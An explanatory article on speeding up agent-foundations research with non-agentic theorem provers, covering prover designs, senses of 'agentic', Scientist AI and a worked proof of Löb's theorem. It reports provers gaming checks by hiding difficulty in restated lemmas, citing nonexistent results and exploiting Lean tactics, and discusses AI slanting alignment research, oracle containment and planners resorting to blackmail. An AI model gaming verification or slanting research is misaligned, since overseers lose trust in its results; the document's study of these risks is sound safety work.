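# Doing agent-foundations research as pure mathematics with non-agentic theorem provers

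## Agent foundations, formal proof and the proposal to join them

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of idealized agents. An agent here is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, and the idealized kind usually has far more computing power than any real machine. Researchers look for definitions and theorems about what such an agent should believe, how it should choose, and how it can reason about itself and other agents. The work began as preparation for building safe artificial intelligence (AI), but much of it reads like mathematical logic. Researchers might therefore speed it up by giving the theorems to software that searches for formal proofs and has no goals and no model of itself.

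### What the field studies

The name "agent foundations" comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California. *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) laid out MIRI's research programme. In July 2016 MIRI gave the paper a new title, beginning with "Agent Foundations", to distinguish this programme from one on machine learning, according to a note added to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). MIRI planned to divide its time about equally between the two (MIRI, *New paper*, 2016).

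*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, the retitled version (Soares and Fallenstein 2014), argues for starting with theory because tests cannot cover situations nobody has imagined. It cites an experiment in which Bird and Layzell set a genetic algorithm to produce an oscillator. The algorithm produced a circuit that used tracks on the motherboard as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. Before trusting a far more capable system, Soares and Fallenstein want to know exactly what problem it should solve and exactly why it solves that problem. Explaining why a system works has to wait until someone builds it, but stating the problem is theoretical work that can begin at once. Their model is computer chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through the tree of possible games. No computer can build the whole tree,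 but it is hard to justify confidence in a practical chess heuristic without knowing that it approximates a search of that tree.

Four parts of this mathematics matter most for the question of automation. Decision theory is the study of which available action is best for an agent, given its preferences and a description of the world that contains it. Logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences that nobody has yet proved or refuted, so that no efficient trader using those probabilities as betting prices can make unlimited profit at bounded risk. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about the output probabilities of programs, including programs that consult the same device. Löb's theorem applies to formal systems that can express facts about their own proofs. If such a system proves "if φ is provable, then φ", it also proves φ.

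In decision theory, an agent works out what would happen after each possible action and takes the one with the best expected result. Soares and Fallenstein explain that this is a problem for a deterministic agent in a deterministic world. The agent will take exactly one action, so asking what would happen if it took another means describing a world in which a fixed algorithm outputs something that it does not output. One example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If the agent plays against an exact copy of itself, standard causal reasoning treats the copy's move as fixed and recommends defection, even though the copy is bound to make the same move. A better theory would respect that logical link, but it would have to explain what counts as a copy, including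 whether the same algorithm in a different programming language counts, or a program that matches the agent's choices only 98% of the time. In 2014 there was still no definition that settled this, and one was needed before anything could be proved.

AIXI, Hutter's idealized agent for arbitrarily complex environments, in its original form stands outside the environment it acts on. Researchers had often asserted informally that it fails as a model of an agent that is part of its world. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) attempt to state these failures formally and prove that they occur in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) come closer to automation in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, where they use the proof-checking software Lean to verify their theorems about programs that read each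 other's source code before they play.

### Formal proofs and the programs that check them

A formal proof is a finite list of lines in an artificial language, where every line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of a few fixed rules. For example, one rule allows writing B after both A and "if A then B". Proofs in journals leave most of these steps for the reader to fill in, but a formal proof includes them all, so a machine can check it without understanding what the lines mean.

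Peano arithmetic is the usual example of a system in which to write such proofs. It is a set of axioms for the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Zero is not the successor of any number, and different numbers have different successors. Further axioms define addition and multiplication step by step. For instance, a + 0 is a, and a plus the successor of b is the successor of a + b. The principle of induction is that a property holds for every number if it holds for zero and if, whenever it holds for a number, it also holds for that number's successor. One can code programs and formal proofs as numbers, so statements such as "this program halts" or "this sentence has a proof" become statements of arithmetic. This is why theorems about idealized agents often mention Peano arithmetic.

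A proof assistant is software in which people write definitions and proofs so that a machine can check every step. Lean is the most relevant here; others include Isabelle and Rocq. Lean's kernel, a small trusted program, accepts or rejects each finished proof. Users rarely write out the full proof themselves. They give higher-level commands called tactics, from which Lean builds the detailed proof for the kernel to check. As *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025) explains, correctness then depends on a body of code small enough for people to audit. The drawback is that users have to deal with details that look trivial to a human reader.

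*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) contains a minimal example:

```lean
theorem symmetry_example (a b : Nat) (h : a = b) : b = a := by
  exact h.symm
```

The first line is the statement. It introduces two natural numbers, a and b, and a hypothesis, h, that a equals b. The claim to prove, that b equals a, follows the last single colon. The second line is the proof, which applies the symmetry of equality to h. In Lean a statement is a type, roughly a kind of object, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. The kernel therefore only has to confirm that "h.symm" has the type "b = a". This check does not depend on what the symbols stand for. If someone replaced the natural numbers with the possible moves in a game, and let a and b be the moves of two programs, the same second line would prove the new theorem.

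Mathematicians now use these tools on much harder material. *Sequencelib* (2026) lists formalization work on the Polynomial Freiman-Ruzsa conjecture, sphere packing and Fermat's Last Theorem.

Finding a proof is harder than checking one. A computer could in principle list every possible proof in Peano arithmetic in order of length, and it would eventually reach a proof of the desired sentence if one exists. If none exists, the search runs forever, and no general method can determine whether there is a proof to find. *No one knows what Peano arithmetic doesn’t know* gives a short argument for this. Suppose a device could always determine whether Peano arithmetic proves a given sentence. For any program T, the device could check the sentence "there is a number N such that T halts after N steps". If Peano arithmetic proves this sentence, T halts, because what Peano arithmetic proves is true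 of the ordinary numbers. If it doesn't, T never halts, because writing out a run that halts would give a proof, however long. The device would therefore solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing showed no program can do.

A limit on proof length guarantees that the search ends, but trying every string would still be impractical, since an alphabet of fifty symbols gives about 10^170 strings of length 100. A useful prover therefore has to choose well where to search. It does not have to be trustworthy, because the kernel rejects a bad proof whatever produced it. Duclaux and colleagues note that the kernel's verdicts can also serve as feedback for the search and perhaps as rewards for training future provers.

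### The worry and the proposal

Soares and Fallenstein chose their topics partly because they thought it unsafe to delegate them to machines. An AI system with incentives to deceive its programmers is a poor choice to design safeguards against deception. Computer vision is different, they argue, because nearly any intelligent system has reason to improve its own vision, whatever its goals. They also argue that unclear problems are harder to delegate. People can ask a machine for better approximations to Bayesian inference, but it would be much harder to delegate "finding good ways to revise how confident you are about claims" before anyone had worked out probability theory. They accept that early smarter-than-human systems could take over part of the work if people can trust those systems' research enough.

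A more general worry underlies this. An AI that is useful for alignment theory, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, has to think about agents. If it is an agent itself, its conclusions also apply to it. It may then work out what its programmers want to hear, how its answers will affect the next system they build, and which answers would serve its own goals. That would give it both the means and a motive to slant its help with the theory.

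One possible safeguard is a "behaviorist genie", which Arbital, a website with explanatory articles on AI alignment, describes as an AI that understands material objects and technology but cannot model minds, possibly including its own, beyond some approved class of simple models. This restriction might make it harder for the AI to manipulate its programmers and to improve itself. But the article also calls the restriction very severe, because it would rule out several obvious ways for the AI to help with alignment.

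The proposal to use formal proof is meant to avoid the choice by separating two senses of "thinking about agents". A system can represent agents as things in the world, including itself and its programmers, or it can manipulate symbols that define an agent in the abstract. For example, one program that Duclaux and colleagues study plays the Prisoner's Dilemma by searching for a proof, of at most k characters, that its opponent will cooperate with it. The program cooperates if it finds such a proof and defects otherwise. Whether it cooperates with a copy of itself is a puzzling question about strings of symbols, which a proof can settle, even though it sounds like a question about self-knowledge.

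Under the proposal, a mathematician would define programs, games and what it means for one program to prove something about another, all from the axioms, and then state a conjecture. A non-agentic prover, which takes a formal statement and returns either a proof or nothing, and pursues no outcome in the world, would try to prove it. The prover's input would include no facts about human psychology or the hardware it runs on, and the kernel would check its output. If this works, people would get help with the theory of agents from a system that has no goals of its own to reason about.

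The idea comes from a debate about whether an AI that only answers questions, often called an oracle, would be safe. *Oracle AI* summarizes an informal argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, that every oracle will be agent-like because it must select correct beliefs from a great many incorrect ones, and such selection is already a form of optimization. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published *Thinking Inside the Box*, on how to control and use an oracle. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want To Be Agent AIs* followed in 2016, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists it among its references.

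*Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, an Arbital page Yudkowsky wrote with others, presents the version with formal proofs in a dialogue by him. One character, Alice, keeps restricting an imagined oracle until all it can do is prove theorems chosen in advance, in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, a standard foundation for mathematics. A verifier reads each proof, outputs a single bit and is then destroyed. The other character, Bob, agrees that this might work but objects that it is useless, because most of MIRI's work lies in thinking up theorems rather than proving them. A comment reproduced with the page compares the device to a very good SAT solver, a program that determines whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula, and which few people would suspect of having plans. The proposal for agent foundations is looser than Alice's final design. Mathematicians would want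 to read the proofs and let them influence the next conjecture, which gives the prover a much wider channel to its users than one bit.

### Three separate questions

The kernel's guarantee is of little use unless formal proof search can find proofs of theorems of this kind. Some questions about idealized agents reduce to a calculation, while others need long arguments about infinite processes and many earlier results. How well search works also matters in practice, because Duclaux and colleagues expect that extending their own analysis to more complex and realistic games will require increasingly automated proof search.

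Many theorems in agent foundations concern programs that refer to themselves, but this alone does not mean that a prover needs a self-model to prove them. A self-model is a system's representation of itself as a particular thing in the world, which it uses to predict or choose its own behaviour. A prover strong enough for the hard cases might still have to keep track of its own search in a way that begins to resemble a self-model, or the way people train such provers might give them one anyway.

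*Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* separates the task of turning an informal claim into a Lean statement that captures its intended meaning from the task of proving that statement. The kernel certifies only the proof, so it will accept a correct proof about a badly chosen definition of an agent. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. He assigns questions such as "Is this math correct?" to normal science, which he distinguishes from "conceptual alignment research". Whether a formula says what its author meant by "agent", and whether that was the right thing to mean, seem to be conceptual questions of this sort, and a kernel cannot check the answers.

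## How machine provers find proofs, and in what sense they lack agency

The kinds of program that could serve as the prover in this proposal find proofs in very different ways and differ in what else they can do. In a notice about one recent prover, Aarhus University describes the strongest current systems as typically "agentic harnesses" around leading language models. Whether a strong prover can also be non-agentic therefore depends on what "agentic" means.

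### Four kinds of prover

A decision procedure takes a statement from a restricted class and always stops with the right answer. In propositional logic, where statements combine simple claims with "and", "or" and "not", a program can use a truth table, which evaluates the statement under every assignment of true and false to the simple claims. With n claims there are 2^n assignments, so thirty claims give about a billion. SAT solvers are usually faster because they rule out many assignments at once. A decision procedure also exists for statements about whole numbers that use addition but not multiplication, but none exists for Peano arithmetic as a whole. Some Lean tactics run a decision procedure and turn its result into a proof for the kernel to check.

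Outside such classes a prover has to search. In tree search, the program starts with the theorem as its only goal and applies one tactic at a time. Each tactic replaces a goal with new ones, or with none if it proves the goal outright. If the goal is "P and Q", one tactic splits it into P and Q, and the program has to prove both. Many tactics might apply to each goal, so the number of goals grows exponentially, and most branches lead nowhere. A neural network trained on earlier proofs therefore suggests tactics and estimates which branches are worth more time. When no goals remain, the program outputs the tactics that proved the theorem.

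AlphaProof is the best-known example. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) explains that it combines a pre-trained language model with AlphaZero, the algorithm that taught itself chess, shogi and Go. Human-written Lean proofs were too scarce for training, so DeepMind trained a version of its Gemini model to translate around one million natural-language problems into Lean. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove the translated statements and trained on each verified proof, which helped it solve harder problems.

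At the 2024 Olympiad, people translated the six problems into formal language by hand. AlphaProof solved three of them, including one that only five contestants solved. A separate geometry system solved a fourth, for a combined score of 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. Contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours, whereas some of the machine solutions took up to three days. AlphaProof also continued training during the contest on variations of the problems that it had generated itself.

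Other provers take a Lean statement and write a complete Lean proof in one go. If the proof doesn't compile, the simplest remedy is to generate another. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (Requena, Letson and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two such models. The developers of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 broke hard theorems into smaller goals and used the successful proofs of those goals as worked examples for further training. Goedel-Prover-V2 also revises its proofs in response to Lean's error messages, and it achieved the best results at the time with models twenty times smaller. On PutnamBench, a set of undergraduate competition problems in Lean, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 7.1% with 1,024 attempts per problem and Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 13.0% with 184.

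Repeated attempts help with theorems the model could nearly prove anyway, but do little for the hard ones. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Fifty attempts give a chance of about 40% when p is 1%, but only about 0.5% when p is 0.01%.

Language-model agents are designed to raise p from one attempt to the next. Requena and colleagues built AxProverBase, which uses a general-purpose language model with no special training in Lean. The model receives the theorem and a page of notes. It may search the web or Mathlib, Lean's main library of formal mathematics, before writing a proof. Lean compiles the proof and returns any errors. If the code contains "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, the model receives the goal that remains at that point. A second language model reviews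 whatever compiles. After a failure, the first model updates its notes and tries again, up to fifty times.

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, which works in a similar loop. In its fuller versions, the language model can call AlphaProof as a tool. One of its example runs concerns a problem from the catalogue of open questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators. The problem is about the sums formed by adding a number whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 to a number whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The question is whether these sums have positive lower density, which means that their share of the first N numbers stays above some fixed positive level once N is large enough.

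The language model guessed that the answer was no and wrote a proof sketch with four unproved steps. AlphaProof proved three of them but failed on the central one. The model then replaced that step with smaller ones, which were to find places where a power of 3 lies close to a power of 4 and to bound the gaps between sums there. After a few more edits, AlphaProof proved the remaining steps.

Provers of any kind can exploit a flaw in the checking software or in the theorem's wording. *LeanTree* (2025) traces false successes among DeepSeek-Prover-V2's published proofs to Lean's library-search tactics. Carefully built systems therefore run further checks on code that compiles.

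### Four meanings of "agentic"

The word covers at least four properties, and a program can have some of them without the others.

One kind of agency is searching towards a goal in the space of proofs. AlphaProof prioritizes tactics it rates as likely to lead to a finished proof, as a chess program does with moves that could lead to checkmate. The goal is to find a string of symbols that meets a condition, and a program can do this without representing anything else.

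Software engineers usually use "agentic" in a different sense, for a program that uses tools in a loop, reading each result before choosing what to do next. How much this matters depends on the tools. A program that can only edit a Lean file affects very little, while one that searches the web sends messages to other people's computers.

A prover has aims about the world if it chooses outputs for their effects beyond the proof. For example, it might pick one valid proof over another because that proof will lead its reader to give the prover more computing power. A non-agentic prover, by definition, has no such aims.

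A program that locates itself in the world has a self-model, which might include the machines it runs on and the people who use it. A self-model isn't an aim, but it would make aims in the world much easier to pursue, since a program that doesn't represent its users can hardly plan for what they will do.

| Kind of prover | Searches towards a proof | Acts in a loop with tools | Has aims about the world | Locates itself in the world |
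|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision procedure (truth table, SAT solver) | Yes, within a class where it always finishes | No | No | No |
| Tree search with a trained network (AlphaProof) | Yes | Only with Lean, one tactic at a time | None in its task or its training reward | Nothing in its task calls for it |
| Whole-proof model (DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Goedel-Prover-V2) | Mostly through repeated sampling | Not in a single attempt; Goedel-Prover-V2 can revise after errors | None in its task | Nothing in its task calls for it |
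| Language-model agent (AxProverBase, AlphaProof Nexus) | Yes | Yes | None in its task, but its general model may have some | Slightly, through its instructions, and perhaps more through its general model |

The bottom row is the difficult one. The language model in AlphaProof Nexus gets a little information about its own situation from its instructions, which describe it as a "world-class mathematician and Lean 4 expert" and mention that it has many tool calls available in each session and that some of the problems may be open. Its notes on failed attempts are mostly about the mathematics, and they serve much the same purpose as a tree search's record of the branches it has tried.

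The general model's pretraining matters more. Its training data includes a large share of what people have written, including material about AI systems, the companies that build them and the ways people test them. A cautious user could cut off web access and reduce the instructions to the Lean statement, and Tsoukalas and colleagues already compile the generated code inside isolated containers. The model's background knowledge is harder to remove, and a proof that passes the kernel doesn't show whether the model used any of that knowledge.

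### What the provers have achieved

Recent results mostly suggest that narrow provers do worse than general ones. If they did as well, researchers could use them, and the difficulty in that bottom row would hardly matter.

Requena and colleagues compared single attempts with the loop, using the same language models for both. On 100 randomly chosen PutnamBench problems, the models on their own solved around 5%, even with twenty independent attempts each. Letting a model see its previous attempt and Lean's errors brought the largest improvement of any component. Longer-term memory brought the second largest. When the model managed its own notes, it proved about 7% more theorems than with a plain record of the last five attempts, at 20% lower total cost. Library and web search helped less. The final version of the agent, using Claude Opus 4.5 and up to fifty rounds, solved 54.7% of PutnamBench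 in one run per problem. The average cost across all the benchmarks was $12.60 per problem, including failures.

The agent also solved 24% of FATE-X, the hardest level of a benchmark in abstract algebra, where DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Goedel-Prover-V2 solved nothing in 64 attempts. But the agent's model is newer and probably much larger, so the comparison within the same model is better evidence of the loop's effect. The loop also widened the differences between models. Claude models proved about three times as many theorems as Gemini models inside it, partly because the Gemini models kept importing parts of older Lean libraries.

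AlphaProof Nexus is a stronger test, because nobody had published solutions to the problems it attempted. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran it on all 353 Erdős problems for which the Formal Conjectures collection had a Lean statement at the time, and it solved nine. Some of these were variants or separate parts of a catalogued problem. Two of the questions had been open for 56 years. Computing cost a few hundred dollars per solved problem, not counting the much larger cost of the attempts on the other 344. The team's experts then checked that each Lean statement matched the original question.

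It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. Gemini had translated these into Lean, so the prover first had to show that each formal definition gave the correct first terms of its sequence. People later reviewed the successes.

In a sample of unsolved problems, the agent often failed by moving the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words, even when its instructions forbade this. In other cases, it relied on nonexistent lemmas that it described as known results. A tired reader could miss either mistake in a prose proof, but in Lean the missing steps show up as gaps.

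Tsoukalas and colleagues then asked how much of the system the nine solutions had needed. The basic version runs independent copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro, each in a loop with Lean. A second version adds AlphaProof, and a third instead adds an evolutionary search, in which copies build on a shared pool of partial proofs. Lean only checks whether a partial proof compiles and whether it is complete, so a cheaper language model ranks the candidates by how promising they look. The full version, used for the original runs, has both additions.

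The basic version solved all nine problems. The full version was two to five times cheaper on two of the harder ones, including the problem about sums of base-3 and base-4 numbers, but cost about twice as much on most of the rest. AlphaProof on its own solved none of the nine, and neither did the basic loop with smaller Gemini models. The test covers only problems that the full version had already solved, so it can't show whether the basic version would have solved others. It also used AlphaProof in its tree-search mode, without the training on variations of a problem that had helped it at the Olympiad. Still, the result fits Requena and colleagues' finding that most of the recent progress seems to come from a strong general model that gets Lean's error messages back and tries again.

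OpenAI's results of August 2026 rely even more on a general model. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents ten results from tests of OpenAI's models. Each result resolves a long-standing open problem or makes substantial progress on one. An internal version of Astra, then OpenAI's next major model, produced them. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI released a 249-page manuscript together with Lean proofs that contain no "sorry". This is good evidence that the formal theorems are true, but weaker evidence about formal proof search, because one can't tell from a Lean proof whether the model found the argument in Lean or worked it out in prose and translated it afterwards.

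Willison (2026), in a blog post with the same title as OpenAI's announcement, gives the cost as under $2,000 per problem, while Scientific American gives $2,000 as the total. Willison also points out that OpenAI didn't disclose how many problems the model had failed on at that price, so its ten successes don't give a success rate. The AlphaProof Nexus study is more useful here because it reports nine successes out of 353. According to Scientific American, many experts became frustrated with the paper's academic rigor as they read it closely, which a correct Lean proof doesn't prevent.

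In September, Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported that Anthropic and Google had also announced advances in AI-driven mathematics. According to a later post by Willison (2026), OpenAI presented a resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, that same month and credited it to another unreleased model. These announcements also concern general models.

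Dedicated provers still exist. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists two, AxiomProver and the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent, that each solved all twelve problems of the 2025 Putnam competition, and a third, Seed-Prover 1.5, that solved eleven. But these are agents too. The developers of Seed-Prover 1.5 trained the model itself to use tools.

For agent foundations, formalizing existing papers in Lean may matter as much as finding new proofs, because much of the theory already exists in prose. *LeanMarathon* (2026) tests a system of agents on two research papers about Erdős problems. Given each paper and a formal version of its main theorems, the system proved all seven target theorems in Lean. The longest development had 14,592 lines and 147 lemmas and theorems. Aristotle, Harmonic's commercial prover, failed on both papers after tens of hours.

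None of these results shows that the provers would do as well on theorems about idealized agents. Tsoukalas and colleagues found their successes concentrated in areas such as combinatorics and number theory, where Mathlib is mature and problems often break into manageable parts. A theorem about logical inductors needs definitions that a general library is unlikely to contain. However, language-model agents wrote the Lean proofs about open-source games that Duclaux and colleagues published in 2026.

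### Is strong proof search already dangerous planning?

Some AI safety researchers doubt that a prover's narrow task makes it safe. In 2021 discussions with the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to do better alignment research would be dangerous because that work is so powerful, and that how narrow or goal-driven its design looked from the outside would matter much less.

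The argument is roughly that a hard problem has an enormous number of possible answers, nearly all of which fail, so whatever finds one that works must be very good at choosing steps for where they lead. On this view, that skill doesn't depend much on the subject, so a machine with enough of it for hard mathematics could apply it to money or people with only a small change. In a conversation in *What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a participant called John puts the danger in "the actual raw difficulty of the search" and thinks it a mistake to look for it only in an AI that makes decisions. *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* applies the idea directly to provers, describing "good" theorem proving as "a hair's breadth away" from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work that people can.

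This argument has some merit. When AlphaProof Nexus failed to prove the central step of the Erdős problem, it broke the step into smaller ones and worked on those, as a planner does with an obstacle. A mathematician who is good at breaking problems down may well be good at planning in general.

A proof succeeds if it satisfies fixed rules, and nobody can make it fail by disagreeing with it. Unlike a proof, a plan succeeds by changing what happens, so a good planner has to consider everything that might get in the way, including people who would like to stop it. Ngo suggested a similar idea in 2021, that a system could plan effectively for goals that concern properties of the plans themselves rather than outcomes in the world.

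A planner trying to make a chess grandmaster lose might look into his private life and find grounds for blackmail. A chess engine can beat grandmasters, but it can't find that plan however strong it becomes, because it searches only over positions on the board. The same should hold for a prover that searches only over tactics and goals in Lean. It could find a longer and cleverer proof, but no sequence of tactics represents asking its users for more computers.

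This reply works well for decision procedures and for tree search as an algorithm. It works less well for trained networks, because the task doesn't determine everything a network learns. Training might produce a network that represents its own hardware or its users if doing so happened to improve results, though it is hard to see how this would help when Lean's proof check is the only measure of success. The reply is weakest for general language models, which already represent the world and at most lack a reason to use that knowledge while proving theorems.

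One version of the worry is specific to agent foundations. A participant in the online debate, guessing at Yudkowsky's view, suggested that a prover investigating optimizing processes might have many of them running inside it, and that one of those could be dangerous even if the proof search wasn't. This seems less worrying for the theorems at issue here than for detailed simulations of realistic agents. A prover can reason about a program without running it, and it couldn't run an uncomputable agent such as AIXI at all. The programs in open-source game theory are also much simpler than anything that could plan an escape. The worry would grow if researchers asked for theorems about large, realistic agents whose behaviour nobody could work out without running them.

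The same participant recalled Yudkowsky saying, in effect, that if a good theorem prover could save the world, building one would be the best available plan. If the recollection is right, part of the dispute is about how useful a prover would be. A prover could be fairly safe and still help little, which was Bob's complaint about the theorem-proving oracle in Yudkowsky's earlier dialogue.

The results above don't settle whether good theorem proving requires near-general intelligence. AlphaProof reached a high standard at the Olympiad as a specialized system, which is some evidence that it doesn't, but general models later solved open problems that AlphaProof alone could not, which is some evidence that it does. The answer also depends on what counts as "good", and there is no agreed threshold. Smaller models failed in the same loop, which suggests that the strength of the general model matters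 but doesn't show which part of its training made the difference. It might be knowledge of published mathematics, practice at long chains of reasoning, or broad knowledge of the world. Only the last would give the safety argument much support.

A more direct test would train one model only on formal mathematics and another on data of all kinds, with equal computing power, and compare them on the same open problems. AlphaProof isn't quite the first kind of model, since it started from a pre-trained language model. Until someone runs this comparison, the success of general agents shows that generality is a convenient way to get strong proof search, but not whether it is necessary.

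Good behaviour during these runs is also only weak evidence that the models have no worldly aims, because the task gives them few chances to act on any and the researchers were measuring proofs. If a general agent misbehaved while proving theorems, that would be a reason to distrust the agent, but it wouldn't show that a tree search over tactics was dangerous.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose Scientist AI, a system designed to be capable without being an agent. It has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data, and a second part uses those theories to estimate the probability of each answer to a question. Both parts represent uncertainty explicitly, so that the system doesn't become overconfident in one theory when several fit the data. Bengio and colleagues would train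 the system to explain what it observes. They would not train it to imitate or please people, because they think those methods are likely to produce hidden goals.

In terms of the four properties, Scientist AI might search very hard for good explanations, but it should have no aims about the world and isn't meant to act in it on its own. Unlike a narrow prover, it models the actual world, which could include people, computers and other AI systems, so its safety depends on training having kept its knowledge separate from aims. A prover that has only seen formal mathematics wouldn't need that separation, because it would have no such knowledge to misuse.

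Scientist AI could help with questions that a prover can't accept as input because they have no formal statement yet. In theorem proving, its natural role would be to guide a separate search by estimating whether a conjecture or an intermediate lemma is true. The kernel would still check the proof, so a wrong estimate would waste time but wouldn't cause a false theorem to be accepted. But the 2025 paper presents a design without testing it on open mathematical problems, so it doesn't show how much of the general agents' strength the design would keep.

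## Löb's theorem, and whether proving it takes a self-model

Löb's theorem concerns what a formal system can prove about its own proofs, so it is a good test of whether a program needs a self-model to prove such theorems. A lot of agent foundations depends on it, and its proof is short enough to check line by line for any step that a prover without a self-model couldn't take.

### How arithmetic describes proofs

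The language of Peano arithmetic has symbols for zero, successor, addition and multiplication, but none for formulas or proofs. In 1931 Kurt Gödel solved this problem by giving every formula a number. For instance, one could assign code 1 to the symbol "0" and code 3 to "=", and store the codes as exponents of the primes 2, 3, 5 and so on. The formula "0 = 0" has the codes 1, 3 and 1, so its number is 2^1 × 3^3 × 5^1 = 270. Every number has only one factorization into primes, so anyone can recover the formula from 270. A proof is a list of formulas, and the same method gives it a number.

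Checking a proof is then a calculation. A program can check whether p is the number of a proof of the formula with number f by factoring p, comparing each line with the axioms and rules, and confirming that the last line is the formula with number f. Arithmetic can express any calculation of this kind, so it contains a formula Proof(p, f) that holds exactly when the check succeeds. Applying the provability operator □ to a formula φ gives □φ, which abbreviates "there is a number p such that Proof(p, ⌜φ⌝)", where ⌜φ⌝ is the number of φ. This is an ordinary claim about whole numbers, like the claim that some equation has a solution.

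The proof of Löb's theorem needs only three facts about □, known as the derivability conditions. Here T is the formal system, and T ⊢ φ means "T proves φ".

- D1: if T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □φ.
- D2: T ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- D3: T ⊢ □φ → □□φ.

D1 holds because any actual proof has a number, and T can carry out the calculation that checks it. D2 holds because one can put a proof of φ after a proof of φ → ψ and add ψ as a final line. D3 holds because the argument for D1 can be carried out inside T. This takes much more work, because T must prove a general statement about checking arbitrary proofs, not just check one particular proof.

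The list doesn't include □φ → φ, which means that if T proves φ, then φ is true. Most people who use T believe this for every φ, but Löb's theorem shows that T can prove it only when T already proves φ, where it adds nothing.

The proof also needs a sentence that refers to itself, which the diagonal lemma provides. For any property F of numbers that T can express, there is a sentence ψ such that T ⊢ ψ ↔ F(⌜ψ⌝). To construct ψ, let d(n) be the number of the sentence obtained by substituting n for the variable in the formula with number n. A program can compute d, so T can express it. Let B(x) be the formula F(d(x)), and let b be the number of B(x). Then ψ is the sentence B(b), which is F(d(b)). By the definition of d, d(b) is the number of B(b), and so of ψ.

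The sentence ψ contains a description of a calculation whose result is ψ's own number, and nothing in ψ works like the word "this" or "I".

### The proof

Martin Löb published the theorem in 1955: if T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ. To prove it, we assume that T ⊢ □φ → φ and apply the diagonal lemma to the property "if the formula with this number is provable, then φ". T proves each of the following lines.

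1. ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ), by the diagonal lemma.
2. ψ → (□ψ → φ), from line 1.
3. □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)), from line 2 by D1.
4. □ψ → □(□ψ → φ), from line 3 by D2.
5. □(□ψ → φ) → (□□ψ → □φ), by D2.
6. □ψ → □□ψ, by D3.
7. □ψ → □φ, from lines 4, 5 and 6.
8. □φ → φ, by assumption.
9. □ψ → φ, from lines 7 and 8.
10. ψ, from lines 1 and 9.
11. □ψ, from line 10 by D1.
12. φ, from lines 9 and 11.

The argument resembles an old paradox about the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". If the sentence is true, its condition holds, so Santa Claus exists. This reasoning proves the sentence, so the sentence is true and Santa Claus exists. The paradox doesn't arise in arithmetic because arithmetic has a formula for provability but none for truth. Getting from "φ is provable" to φ requires the assumption on line 8, and without it the argument stops at line 7.

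Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows directly from Löb's theorem when φ is a contradiction, written ⊥. In that case, □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to the statement that T is consistent, meaning that T does not prove ⊥. If T proves this statement, then by Löb's theorem T also proves ⊥. So a consistent system that satisfies the three conditions cannot prove its own consistency.

### What machines have checked

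The twelve lines are easy to formalize once somebody has proved D1, D2, D3 and the diagonal lemma for a particular system. Proving these takes most of the work, especially D3. *A Machine-Assisted Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* (Paulson, 2021) describes a formalization of both theorems in the proof assistant Isabelle, apparently the first machine verification of the second. The formalization closely follows a detailed proof by Świerczkowski that replaces Peano arithmetic with a theory of hereditarily finite sets, meaning finite sets whose members are themselves hereditarily finite sets.

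Using hereditarily finite sets instead of Peano arithmetic makes coding easier. In arithmetic, you have to build lists out of numbers, by a device such as prime factorization, before you can say anything about formulas. Finite sequences are much easier to define in set theory. According to *A Mechanised Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems using Nominal Isabelle* (2021), Shankar also used hereditarily finite sets, while O'Connor and Harrison used Peano arithmetic, as Gödel had done.

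The FormalizedFormalLogic group maintains Foundation, a Lean library of mathematical logic that includes the incompleteness theorems. Its separate package *ProvabilityLogic* deals with logics of provability and was still under development in July 2026.

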